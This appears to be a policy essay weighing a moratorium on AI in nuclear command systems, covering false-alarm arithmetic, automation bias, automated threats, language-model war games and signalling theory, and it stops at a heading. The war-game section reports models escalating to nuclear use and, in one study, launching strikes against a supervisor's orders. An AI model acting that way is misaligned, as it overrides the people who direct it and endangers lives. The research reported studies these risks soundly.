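Even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose one ambiguous event in a million is a real attack. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000. Out of a million events, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and, 99% of the time, the one attack. The chance that a given alarm is real is

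0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

If engineers make false flags ten times rarer, the detector flags about ten harmless events instead of 100, and the chance that an alarm is real rises to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10), or about 9%. Officers face 90 fewer false alarms, which is a large improvement. But about ten of every eleven alarms are still false, so a president who launched whenever the detector gave a warning would usually be starting a war by mistake.

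Suppose a second check, such as a radar or an officer with separate information, also recognises 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100.

| Detector's false flags | Chance an alarm is real | Chance after the second check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 harmless events | About 1% | About 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 harmless events | About 9% | About 91% |

Neither improvement gives much certainty without the other. But a state that required both checks to confirm an attack would miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%. A state whose forces can survive a first strike can accept the extra misses more easily than one that plans to launch on warning.

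The last column also assumes that the two checks make independent errors. An officer who sees only the software's rating is not a second check. If a command installs a better network and then removes the old displays because they seem redundant, it could move from 49% at the top right of the table to 9% at the bottom left.

One in a million is only an illustration, and the right figure changes with politics. If one ambiguous event in 10,000 were a real attack during a severe crisis, about half of the original detector's alarms would be real. Satellite data can't provide that figure, so someone has to judge how likely the enemy is to attack. Any single probability that a program reports already depends on an assumption about that likelihood.

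A US Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, written after the 1980 alarms, counted 3,703 alarms in 18 months, almost seven a day. Staff routinely dismissed most of them, but 147 were serious enough that staff had to assess whether they might be an attack. Software that safely removed most of these would reduce the chances for a serious mistake.

### Whether officers would question the software

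*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system to see who would change their answers.

How much people relied on the machine's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly averse to the advice. People with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent or well tested.

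This pattern is worrying for nuclear command because a short course on a new system might teach officers just enough to trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public doing an online task. A warning officer has years of training, colleagues to consult and much stronger reasons to avoid a mistake, but only minutes to decide. The experiment shows that trust in AI varies with experience, but its results are not enough to predict how often a trained crew would approve a false warning.

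In real cases, operators have both trusted and distrusted automated systems. Petrov doubted his computer, while the Patriot crews in Iraq trusted theirs and shot down friendly aircraft. In Saltini's crisis exercises, many participants preferred traditional systems to AI. Automation bias is therefore a serious possibility, but moratorium proponents overstate the evidence if they treat it as every crew's normal response.

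More accurate software could make the problem worse. If a system removes nearly all the routine false alarms, its operators get less practice at catching errors and more reason to believe the next warning. In the example above, they would still need to reject about ten false alarms for every real one.

### Threats carried out by a computer

Schwartz and Horowitz studied a different danger, that a government might automate nuclear launch to make its threats more persuasive. A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat could be suicidal, but that risk would not stop a computer from launching.

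In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read another version, in which he threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or another European country if NATO does so. In some versions Putin keeps control of the launch. In others, an AI system will launch automatically, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched it on.

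The researchers ran the experiment three times:

- **800 members of the British public, September 2023.** Participants put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat was 20%, compared with 10.9%.
- **About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024.** The researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automated threats were still more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy them was no longer statistically significant.
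- **117 members of parliament, October 2024.** The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% for the automated threat and 38.5% for the other, which was not a significant difference. They were nevertheless about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat.

For the MPs, automation made the threat more effective but not significantly more credible. The researchers suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have found it easier to justify backing down. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats "were more credible" and made respondents more willing to back down. That describes the public samples better than the MPs.

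The result for MPs deserves more weight than the public results because politicians would influence the response, but it is also less certain. The sample was small, and the effect was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale. An MP answering a survey bears none of the pressure or responsibility of a prime minister in a crisis. A real government would probably also doubt whether the threatening state was telling the truth about its machine, whereas in the survey intelligence agencies had confirmed the claim.

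The experiments have little bearing on the case for an American dead hand, because Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States, whereas the fictional Putin is using nuclear threats to protect an invasion. The results do suggest that an aggressor might be tempted to automate its weapons, which would increase the risk of war whether or not the automation worked as designed. Members of the public in the first study put the risk of an accidental launch 13 percentage points higher with automation than without it. The MPs' estimates showed no significant difference.

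### Language models as leaders

Most experiments on AI and nuclear escalation ask language models to make decisions that governments say they will leave to people. As Payne acknowledges in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." But such models already advise human strategists, he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The experiments are relevant to that advisory role, but they are not evidence about networks that classify sensor data, because those networks do not choose strategies.

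The early study that drew the most attention, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. It had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of fictional nations while another model described the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common than escalation and nuclear use was rare. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar risks in 12 newer models, and better reasoning did not remove them. In simulations, some of the models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

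In Payne's own tournament, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

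All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and most of it resulted from accidents that Payne programmed into the simulation. These occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action. Models reached the top of the scale three times, once because Gemini chose to and twice because accidents pushed GPT-5.2 there. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* examines this part of the design. Three events are far too few to compare accidents with deliberate choices, and Payne set how often accidents happened.

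Other parts of the design may have encouraged escalation. The games had winners and losers, and in one scenario a model read that its opportunity "may not come again". Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) set AI players against each other in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, expecting similar results. Over several turns, the players made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. This surprised the researchers, so they raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

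The broadest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and repeated each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

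Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of these answers. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts games instead of answers. His tournament had about 31 decisions per game, so if each had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of the games would include it. To reach 95%, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%. Repeated decisions can therefore turn a small risk per decision into a large risk per game, but they do not explain the whole difference.

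How often a model chooses nuclear use depends heavily on the set-up, so it makes little sense to say that a model has one fixed tendency to start a nuclear war. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers in the benchmark but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament. In a third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), it launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and the language of the prompt. Language made a large difference to some other models. In two of the scenarios, three Claude models launched 52 times in English but only five times in 180 runs in Japanese.

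The benchmark's most useful finding for decision support is that models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asked once could be advised to make a nuclear threat, while a colleague who asked the same question might not. Asking many times would reveal the inconsistency but would not show which answer was wise. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts and also chose nuclear use most often.

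Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and real advisers can ask for more information or combine several options. Military systems may also behave differently from the general models the researchers tested. Developers had already replaced some of those models by the time the paper appeared. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. None of these studies measured whether a model's advice changes what an experienced person decides, which is the effect that matters most for NC3.

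### AI outside nuclear command

A moratorium on AI in NC3 would leave some of the most serious risks in place. Submarines and mobile missile launchers protect a state's second-strike capability because they are hard to find. Horowitz and colleagues think machine learning could help militaries search large amounts of data for these forces, and that uncrewed vessels could follow submarines. They also point out that a disarming strike would be hard, because the attacker would have to track its targets until the weapons arrived.

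Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers, and an enemy has an independent 80% chance of locating each one when it attacks. The enemy would have only about a 1% chance of finding all 20, and on average four would survive. If the chance of locating each launcher rose to 95%, the chance of finding them all would rise to 36%, and on average one would survive. In practice, bad weather or a successful decoy could affect many searches at once, so errors would not be independent. Still, a state with a small force could reasonably worry about an improvement in detection that would matter little to a state with several hidden submarines.

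Jack Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, warns that a state that loses confidence in its ability to retaliate has more reason to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, such a state is also the most likely to accept risky automation in its own nuclear forces. One country's use of AI in intelligence could therefore lead another to want AI in its nuclear command. Horowitz and colleagues also expect a state that falls behind in conventional military AI to rely more heavily on nuclear weapons.

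Other risks would reach nuclear command from outside. Shanahan describes fake recordings of political leaders and AI-written disinformation that distorts the signs analysts use to judge whether an attack is coming. An enemy might also break into the command system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) in which many human players attacked an opponent's nuclear command when they had the cyber tools to do so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such a tool launched a nuclear attack. If AI makes these tools easier to develop, a moratorium confined to NC3 will not stop their development.

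The table separates these risks. It assumes that a state keeps neural networks, including language models, out of NC3 and honours the promise.

| Risk | Effect of the moratorium |
|---|---|
| A network mistakes a harmless event for an attack | Removed from NC3 |
| Officers trust such a network too readily | Removed, though they may still trust older software too much |
| A language model in NC3 recommends a nuclear threat | Removed |
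| Bad chips, training tapes and sensor faults cause alarms | Remains, and any help from neural networks is lost |
| Rule-based software launches automatically | Remains |
| AI in an intelligence agency gives leaders a misleading picture | Remains |
| AI helps an enemy find submarines or mobile launchers | Remains |
| AI helps an enemy attack the command system or spread false information | Remains |

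The boundary between the first three rows and the others could shift because the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. After integration, a moratorium would have to cover more conventional software or exclude more of the software that influences nuclear decisions.

A moratorium might still reduce risks it does not directly address. Shanahan argues that merely believing a rival is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising. A pledge that eased that fear would reduce the pressure to strike early, even if the rival kept using its submarine-hunting software. Unlike the first three rows of the table, this benefit depends on rivals believing the pledge.

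### Evidence that could change minds

The strongest evidence against a moratorium on early-warning networks would come from running one alongside the existing system and comparing their errors. Engineers could also test the network on recordings of past false alarms that were not in its training data. If it made fewer errors than the existing system, and made them on different events, it would be valuable as an extra source, and supporters of a moratorium would have to explain why states should forgo it. If it failed on the same events, or missed attacks in realistic tests, the case for a moratorium would be stronger.

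Governments could test the human check by giving trained crews identical exercises, some with the new software and some without it, and planting false warnings among the simulated attacks. Suppose crews caught 95% of the false warnings with the old displays but only 80% with the new ones. Researchers would need about 75 false warnings in each group, with independent results, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Such a result would undermine the view that a human-control pledge provides enough protection. If crews did equally well with the software, the argument from automation bias would be much weaker. The exercises would also have to count the simulated attacks that crews wrongly dismissed.

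A useful experiment on decision support would compare experienced officials advised by a language model with others advised only by human staff. Evidence that the model's advice made officials more inclined towards nuclear threats, or led them to consider fewer alternatives, would support keeping language models out of this role. The middle view would gain support if the advice helped officials find ways the staff had missed to end a crisis.

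Those who say that modernisation needs AI would have to show that neural networks clearly outperform good rule-based software. Advocates of automatic retaliation would need evidence that it deters a first strike when the enemy cannot be certain the system is switched on, and that this benefit outweighs the added risk of an accidental launch.

Much of this evidence would be secret, but governments could publish error counts without describing the sensors involved, as the Senate did in 1980.

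## Whether a rival would believe the pledge

A moratorium can ease a rival's fears only if the rival believes it. Russia might doubt that the United States was keeping its word, which is mainly a problem of verification. Or it might accept that the United States had removed the software but still learn nothing about what Washington meant to do with its missiles. Since the early Cold War, psychologists and political scientists have tried to work out when one side's restraint should change the other side's mind.

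### The security dilemma

A state that arms out of fear can look much like one that arms to attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this problem. The dilemma is that many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even when none of them wants a war. Jervis compares it to a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, yet a hunter who suspects that another will leave has good reason to leave first.

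Leaders who do not understand the dilemma make it worse, because they assume the rival knows their intentions are peaceful. When the rival arms in response, they take this as proof of aggression. If STRATCOM installed a neural network to detect attacks sooner, American officers would think of it as protection, but Russian officers might see it as preparation for nuclear war or fear that it could mistake a Russian test for an attack.

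How much a state fears betrayal depends on how badly betrayal would harm it. According to Jervis, a state that a surprise attack cannot destroy can risk waiting to see what its rival does. A state with second-strike capability is in this position.

### Osgood's plan

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that rivals could run an arms race backwards. He set out the plan in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* and called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. He had explained the idea to a student group the previous autumn, as The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) records. Each side already answered the other's military moves so reliably, he argued, that it might answer peaceful ones too. His main rules were these:

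1. Announce the step in advance, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
2. Carry it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
3. Invite the rival to respond, but do not demand it.
4. Keep the ability to retaliate.
5. Start with small risks and take larger ones only if the rival responds.

The 1965 article *Unilateral Initiatives* does not count a step as a genuine initiative if it comes with a demand that the rival match it. It also recommends publicising the step inside the rival's country where possible.

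A moratorium could follow all these rules. Washington might announce in January that from June no neural network would contribute to its threat ratings, invite Russia and China to publish limits of their own, and begin in June whether or not they did. American submarines would stay on patrol throughout. But Osgood expected rivals to misunderstand words until actions made them clear, and rivals would find it hard to see that the United States had not installed a network.

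Osgood suggested that the United States make its early-warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first. Presumably the system would have alerted Moscow to American launches as well as Washington to Soviet ones. That would have deprived an attacker of surprise but taken little from a country with no plans to attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling relied less on psychology when he wrote about reciprocal measures in 1961. He thought that rivals could adjust their forces to each other without a treaty, because both gain from anything that makes an unwanted war less likely. Each side continues its restraint as long as the other does. Jervis also takes from Schelling the idea of dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats once, and neither gains enough from cheating once to give up the remaining bargains.

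### How far a pledge should change a rival's estimate

A costly signal is an action from which a rival can infer a state's intentions, because a hostile state would be less willing to take it than a benign one. Here, a benign state prefers mutual restraint to gaining an advantage, and a hostile state has the opposite preference.

Suppose Russia thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States is benign. It also thinks that a benign United States would declare a moratorium with probability 0.9 and a hostile one with probability 0.8. After hearing the declaration, Russia should put the chance that the United States is benign at

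(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 43%.

Suppose a hostile United States would make the same declaration with a probability of only 0.3. The probability that the United States is not hostile, given the declaration, is then 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.18), or about 67%. Russia learns more from the same wording because a hostile United States would be less likely to use it.

| Chance that a hostile state would pledge | Russia's belief after a pledge | Russia's belief after a refusal |
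|---|---|---|
| 80% | 43% | 25% |
| 30% | 67% | 9% |

The top row describes the human-control pledges fairly well. They were easy for governments to make, so a state that made one probably gained little trust. But if nearly every state would make an easy pledge, a rival learns more from a refusal than from a pledge. In the example, pledging raises Russia's estimate by three points and refusing lowers it by 15.

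In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can sink costs, which means taking a loss now, for instance by cancelling a software programme it has already funded. Or it can tie its hands, so that it takes a loss only if it breaks its word, for instance by making the promise so publicly that voters would punish a reversal.

A pledge that requires sacrifice reassures a rival only if a hostile state would be less willing to make it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) concludes that reassurance works if trustworthy states will take more risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a reason to expect this. Both kinds of state suffer equally if a rival exploits their restraint, but a hostile state also gives up its chance to exploit the rival.

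### What restraint costs if AI is dangerous or useful

What a state gives up under a moratorium depends on what installing AI would do for it. Each number in the tables below is the value of an outcome to the United States. Russia faces the same choice with the same values.

If AI in NC3 mainly endangers its owner, the values might be:

| | Russia abstains | Russia installs AI |
|---|---|---|
| **United States abstains** | 3 | 1 |
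| **United States installs AI** | 2 | 0 |

The United States does better by keeping AI out of its nuclear command systems, whatever Russia does. It would keep a pledge to do so even if nobody were watching, which makes the pledge very believable. But a hostile United States would make the same pledge, so Russia would learn hardly anything from it about American intentions.

If AI gives its owner an edge, the values change:

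| | Russia abstains | Russia installs AI |
|---|---|---|
| **United States abstains** | 2 | 0 |
| **United States installs AI** | 3 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off if neither installed AI than if both did, but each gains a point by installing it whatever the other does. A government that abstained anyway would show that it valued something more than that advantage. Russia would also know that the government would always be tempted to cheat.

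In the intermediate case, which resembles the stag hunt, each side prefers restraint only if the other also restrains itself:

| | Russia abstains | Russia installs AI |
|---|---|---|
| **United States abstains** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States installs AI** | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other side will abstain, abstaining is worth 3*p* on average and installing AI is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Abstaining is at least as good when *p* is 50% or more. If a benign United States would keep its pledge and a hostile one would secretly break it, then *p* for Russia is the chance it assigns to the United States being benign. At 43%, Russia would still install the software, and at 67% it would abstain. This is the only case in which Russia's best choice depends on whether it trusts Washington.

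Governments probably disagree about which table describes their situation, and the answer may differ from one use of AI to another. General Cotton's case for AI implies that it gives an edge, while Saltini's argument implies that networks in critical systems endanger the state that owns them. She found that all five NPT nuclear-weapon states feared a rival would adopt military AI before they did, which suggests that many officials think the other side's choice matters.

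### How large the first step has to be

Kydd's answer to deep distrust is to build trust in stages. In his model, as Yoder and Haynes present it, two states meet twice. A benign state has the values of the intermediate table, and a hostile one has those of the table in which AI gives an edge. Let the issue at the second meeting have size 1 and the issue at the first have size *α*. With 40% trust on each side, the calculation runs as follows:

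- **A hostile state** loses *α* by faking restraint at the first meeting, because restraint costs it one point whatever the other side does. There is a 40% chance that the other side is benign, in which case the hostile state gains 2 points by exploiting it at the second meeting. It will fake restraint if *α* is less than 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.
- **A benign state** that restrains itself at the first meeting gains a point if the other side is benign and loses one if it is hostile, an average loss of 0.2*α*. The trust it earns is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 at the second meeting. It will take the risk if *α* is no more than 4.

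The first step therefore separates the two kinds of state only if its size is between 0.8 and 4. A moratorium on AI in NC3 is a small step compared with a treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, so a hostile government could fake the moratorium and lose little compared with what it hoped to gain by exploiting such a treaty later. This is a problem for Osgood, who wanted to start small. Small steps work better if the later steps are also small, as in Schelling's series of bargains, because then no later gain is large enough to justify a long deception.

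Distrust also narrows the range. If each side starts with only 10% trust, the same calculation gives a range of 0.2 to 0.25. A suitable first step exists in theory, but a real government could hardly measure the stakes well enough to find it.

### Fear of attack and fear of accidents

Russia might fear that the United States is planning a first strike or that an American machine will make a mistake. Rivals have long had both worries. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling noted hints from Khrushchev and his colleagues that seagulls or meteors could look like aircraft or missiles on radar.

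A moratorium on AI in early warning would do little to calm fears of a first strike. Jervis classes warning systems as defensive, along with fortifications, because they cannot be used to seize territory. A state planning to attack might want to see the retaliation coming, but it knows when the war will start, so it needs a first alert less than a state that expects to be attacked. Giving up better warning could therefore hurt a peaceful state more than an aggressor, whereas a costly signal has to be harder for the aggressor to send.

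Other kinds of restraint would reveal more about a state's intentions. A state that stopped using AI to find submarines and mobile launchers would give up something an aggressor values highly, but a moratorium on NC3 would not cover most of that software. Within NC3, the nearest equivalent is probably AI that plans strikes or rapidly assigns missiles to new targets. Russia would learn more about American intentions from a moratorium that covered those functions than from one limited to warning.

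A moratorium is better suited to easing the fear of accidents. Even a hostile government does not want to start a nuclear war by mistake, so Russia could believe that Washington wanted a safe system without believing that it was friendly. The promise is most credible if AI endangers the country that uses it, but a hostile country would then have the same reason to make the promise, so this is also when it reveals least about intent. A pledge of human control offers the same kind of reassurance, but only about launches that no person ordered.

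By declaring a moratorium for safety reasons, the United States would be admitting that it did not trust its own AI. Russia could treat that admission as evidence about the technology. Suppose Russia sees a 30% chance that neural networks are too unreliable for early warning, and expects the United States to declare a moratorium with probability 0.8 after bad test results and 0.2 after good ones. The declaration should then raise Russia's estimate to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. But Russia might suspect a trick to slow its own programme. If it put the probability of a declaration after good results at 0.7, its estimate would rise only to about 33%.

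Washington could answer that suspicion by going without the software and publishing its error counts. If this evidence persuaded Russian officers that the networks were dangerous, they would have reason to keep them out of their own system even if they thought the United States was hostile.

The admission could also alarm Russia. American commanders have praised AI for years, so if Washington announced that neural networks were unreliable, Russian officers might conclude that these networks were already close to American nuclear weapons. The announcement would need to specify which functions had never used such networks and which had stopped using them.

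### Laboratory tests

The American psychologist Svenn Lindskold ran the best-known tests of Osgood's plan, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. In one experiment, people played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. The opponent followed Osgood's plan with some players, and the rest served as a control group. Some players chose before the opponent, some at the same time and some afterwards. Those who chose last could exploit a cooperative opponent without any risk in that round.

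Players facing Osgood's strategy cooperated more than the control group in all three arrangements, including the one that left the opponent most exposed. The difference lasted into a final block of rounds in which the opponent no longer retaliated against players who exploited it. In the control group, the players who chose last cooperated less than the others, so choosing last did tempt players to exploit their opponent.

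A related experiment examined whether an opponent should show toughness before making peace. Players could impose penalties on the opponent, which responded with an equal penalty, a larger or smaller one, or none. The opponent then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. At first, players who had faced equal retaliation cooperated more than those who had faced larger or smaller penalties. This difference later faded, perhaps because the opponent did not punish players who took advantage of its promises. An opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally, so the experiment gives only limited support to the idea that an opponent must show toughness first.

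These results are encouraging, but the players risked only points in a game, and they could see after each round whether the opponent had kept its promise. Russia could not observe American warning software in that way.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. A computer paired them at random and made each player benign or hostile by setting their cash payoffs. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. They played two rounds, and the stakes in the first ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much. Between rounds they guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

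Cooperation was a more informative signal when the stakes were higher, as the model predicts. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves in the first round at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. The best rate for benign pairs was just over 40% across all levels of trust and 54% at the highest level, where nearly half of the pairs still failed to cooperate although both players would have gained. At the lowest level of trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

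Some players earned less because they were too pessimistic. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round was worth an average of 91 cents, and refusing was worth 65 cents. Among benign players who should have cooperated, those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. The players were students, and experienced officials may reason better. But officials also have far more to lose, and their nuclear rivals' intentions are not assigned by a computer, as the players' types were.

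### Suspicion, weakness and new leaders

A very suspicious rival might discount any friendly act. If Russia initially saw only a 10% chance that the United States was benign, the more informative pledge in the earlier example would raise that estimate to 25%. A suspicious government would probably also assume that hostile states make such promises readily, and its estimate would then rise only to 11%.

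In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) compare three American and Soviet initiatives and conclude that a rival will interpret such a signal correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. They note that the Reagan administration dismissed a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests as propaganda, partly because Moscow seemed to have finished its testing already. Moscow could dismiss an American moratorium on AI in nuclear command for a similar reason. If the Pentagon is in no hurry to use AI there, as Scharre and Depp believe, Moscow could reasonably doubt that Washington was giving up much.

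Osgood would reply that a state should take several steps. If each step were as informative as the stronger pledge, two of them would raise a 40% belief to 86% and a 10% belief to 50%. This assumes that a hostile state that faked the first step would be no more likely than other hostile states to fake the second. But a government engaged in a long deception would fake both. The steps should therefore differ, so that each one requires a hostile state to give up something new. For example, a pause on AI in warning systems might come first, followed by limits on software for planning strikes.

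How a government announces its restraint also affects whether a rival believes it. Bidgood and Revill recommend discussing an initiative with the rival privately first, so that it looks less like a publicity stunt. They also favour steps that involve sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and want the state to show publicly that it has carried them out, even if nobody reciprocates. The rival can help too, by asking questions. In an annex to their study, the analyst Tong Zhao suggests that other governments ask Beijing about the points that determine whether its promise never to use nuclear weapons first is credible. Russia or China could ask Washington similar questions about an American moratorium.

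Another objection is that a rival will take restraint for weakness. Jervis acknowledges that if a state seems to have no choice but to cooperate, its rival can threaten to stop cooperating unless it receives more. But he argues that states mostly ask whether a rival would stand firm in a particular dispute. A decision to keep neural networks out of warning centres is weak evidence of whether the United States would defend an ally, and it leaves every American weapon in place.

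Attaching conditions to a pledge offers more protection but makes a rival's response harder to interpret. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a tension between inducing cooperation now and building long-term trust. If the United States promised to renew its moratorium only if Russia matched it, even a hostile Russia might agree to keep American software out of service. The United States would have obtained restraint but learned little about Russian intentions.

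Changes of leadership are harder to deal with because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors. Even a rival that trusts the current president has to think about the next one. Legislation like section 1638, the American statute on human action in nuclear decisions, helps because a new president could not repeal it alone. A law that cut off funds for neural networks in NC3 would be stronger than a statement of policy, and a president who wanted to reverse it would have to argue for that publicly.

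Private companies can also make a pledge more credible. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that leaders can reveal their real intentions simply by stating them if businesses then make costly changes because they expect cooperation. If defence contractors closed their NC3 machine-learning teams after a moratorium, that would be evidence of this kind, but weaker than the closure of a missile factory, because the engineers and much of the software could move to other military projects and return later.

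These methods suit the United States better than its main rivals. The Russian and Chinese governments face no comparable risk from an independent legislature or voters, so their promises would tie their hands less. Both governments could sink costs instead, for example by cancelling a programme that American intelligence already knew about.

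## Whether rivals have reciprocated unilateral restraint

Governments have tried unilateral restraint with real weapons, and researchers have studied it in laboratory games. Rival governments' responses have ranged from making a matching pledge within eight days to signing a treaty and secretly breaking it.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but reserved the right to resume if others kept testing. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. The United States and Britain tested through the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed at the end of September.

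The announcement still put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, and the American and British leaders agreed with Nikita Khrushchev to hold a conference of scientists on how to monitor a test ban. When the conference ended in August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, provided the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then all three countries stopped testing. The Soviet pledge helped bring this about, but so did the scientists' work and the explicit American condition.

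Time reported in 1959 that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were uneasy about the testing halt because it hindered research on compact weapons with less fallout. Eisenhower overruled them and extended the halt by two months. That December he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. From then on, the moratorium depended on loosely worded national statements.

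Other countries could detect tests in the atmosphere but could easily miss a small underground explosion. The definition of a test was also open to interpretation. In 1960 and 1961, scientists at Los Alamos secretly conducted about 35 experiments that the American government did not count as tests. The largest had a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of TNT.

Moscow announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume testing. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes the decision to the deadlock in Geneva over inspecting underground explosions, although the Berlin crisis probably contributed. The Soviet Union then conducted more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion in history. It must have prepared much of that series while the moratorium was still in force. The United States began testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did, according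 to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records that President Kennedy had promised not to resume nuclear testing in the atmosphere. He abandoned that promise after a series of Soviet tests, and American atmospheric tests began again in April 1962. In a speech on 10 June 1963, he made a new pledge that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. On 2 July, Khrushchev said he would accept a treaty that left out underground tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty on 5 August that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

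The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated these weeks as a test of the kind of plan Charles Osgood had proposed, but other influences make the test hard to interpret. Kennedy also announced in his speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, and the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had given both leaders a strong reason to reduce the danger of war. Public alarm about fallout added to the pressure.

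Kennedy's pledge also gave up little. The United States and the Soviet Union had both finished their atmospheric tests at the end of 1962, and both could continue testing underground. TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing* counts 1,054 American tests between 1945 and 1992, of which roughly two-thirds came after the treaty. By leaving out underground tests, the negotiators avoided the argument over inspections that had ruined the earlier talks. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

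### Nixon and biological weapons

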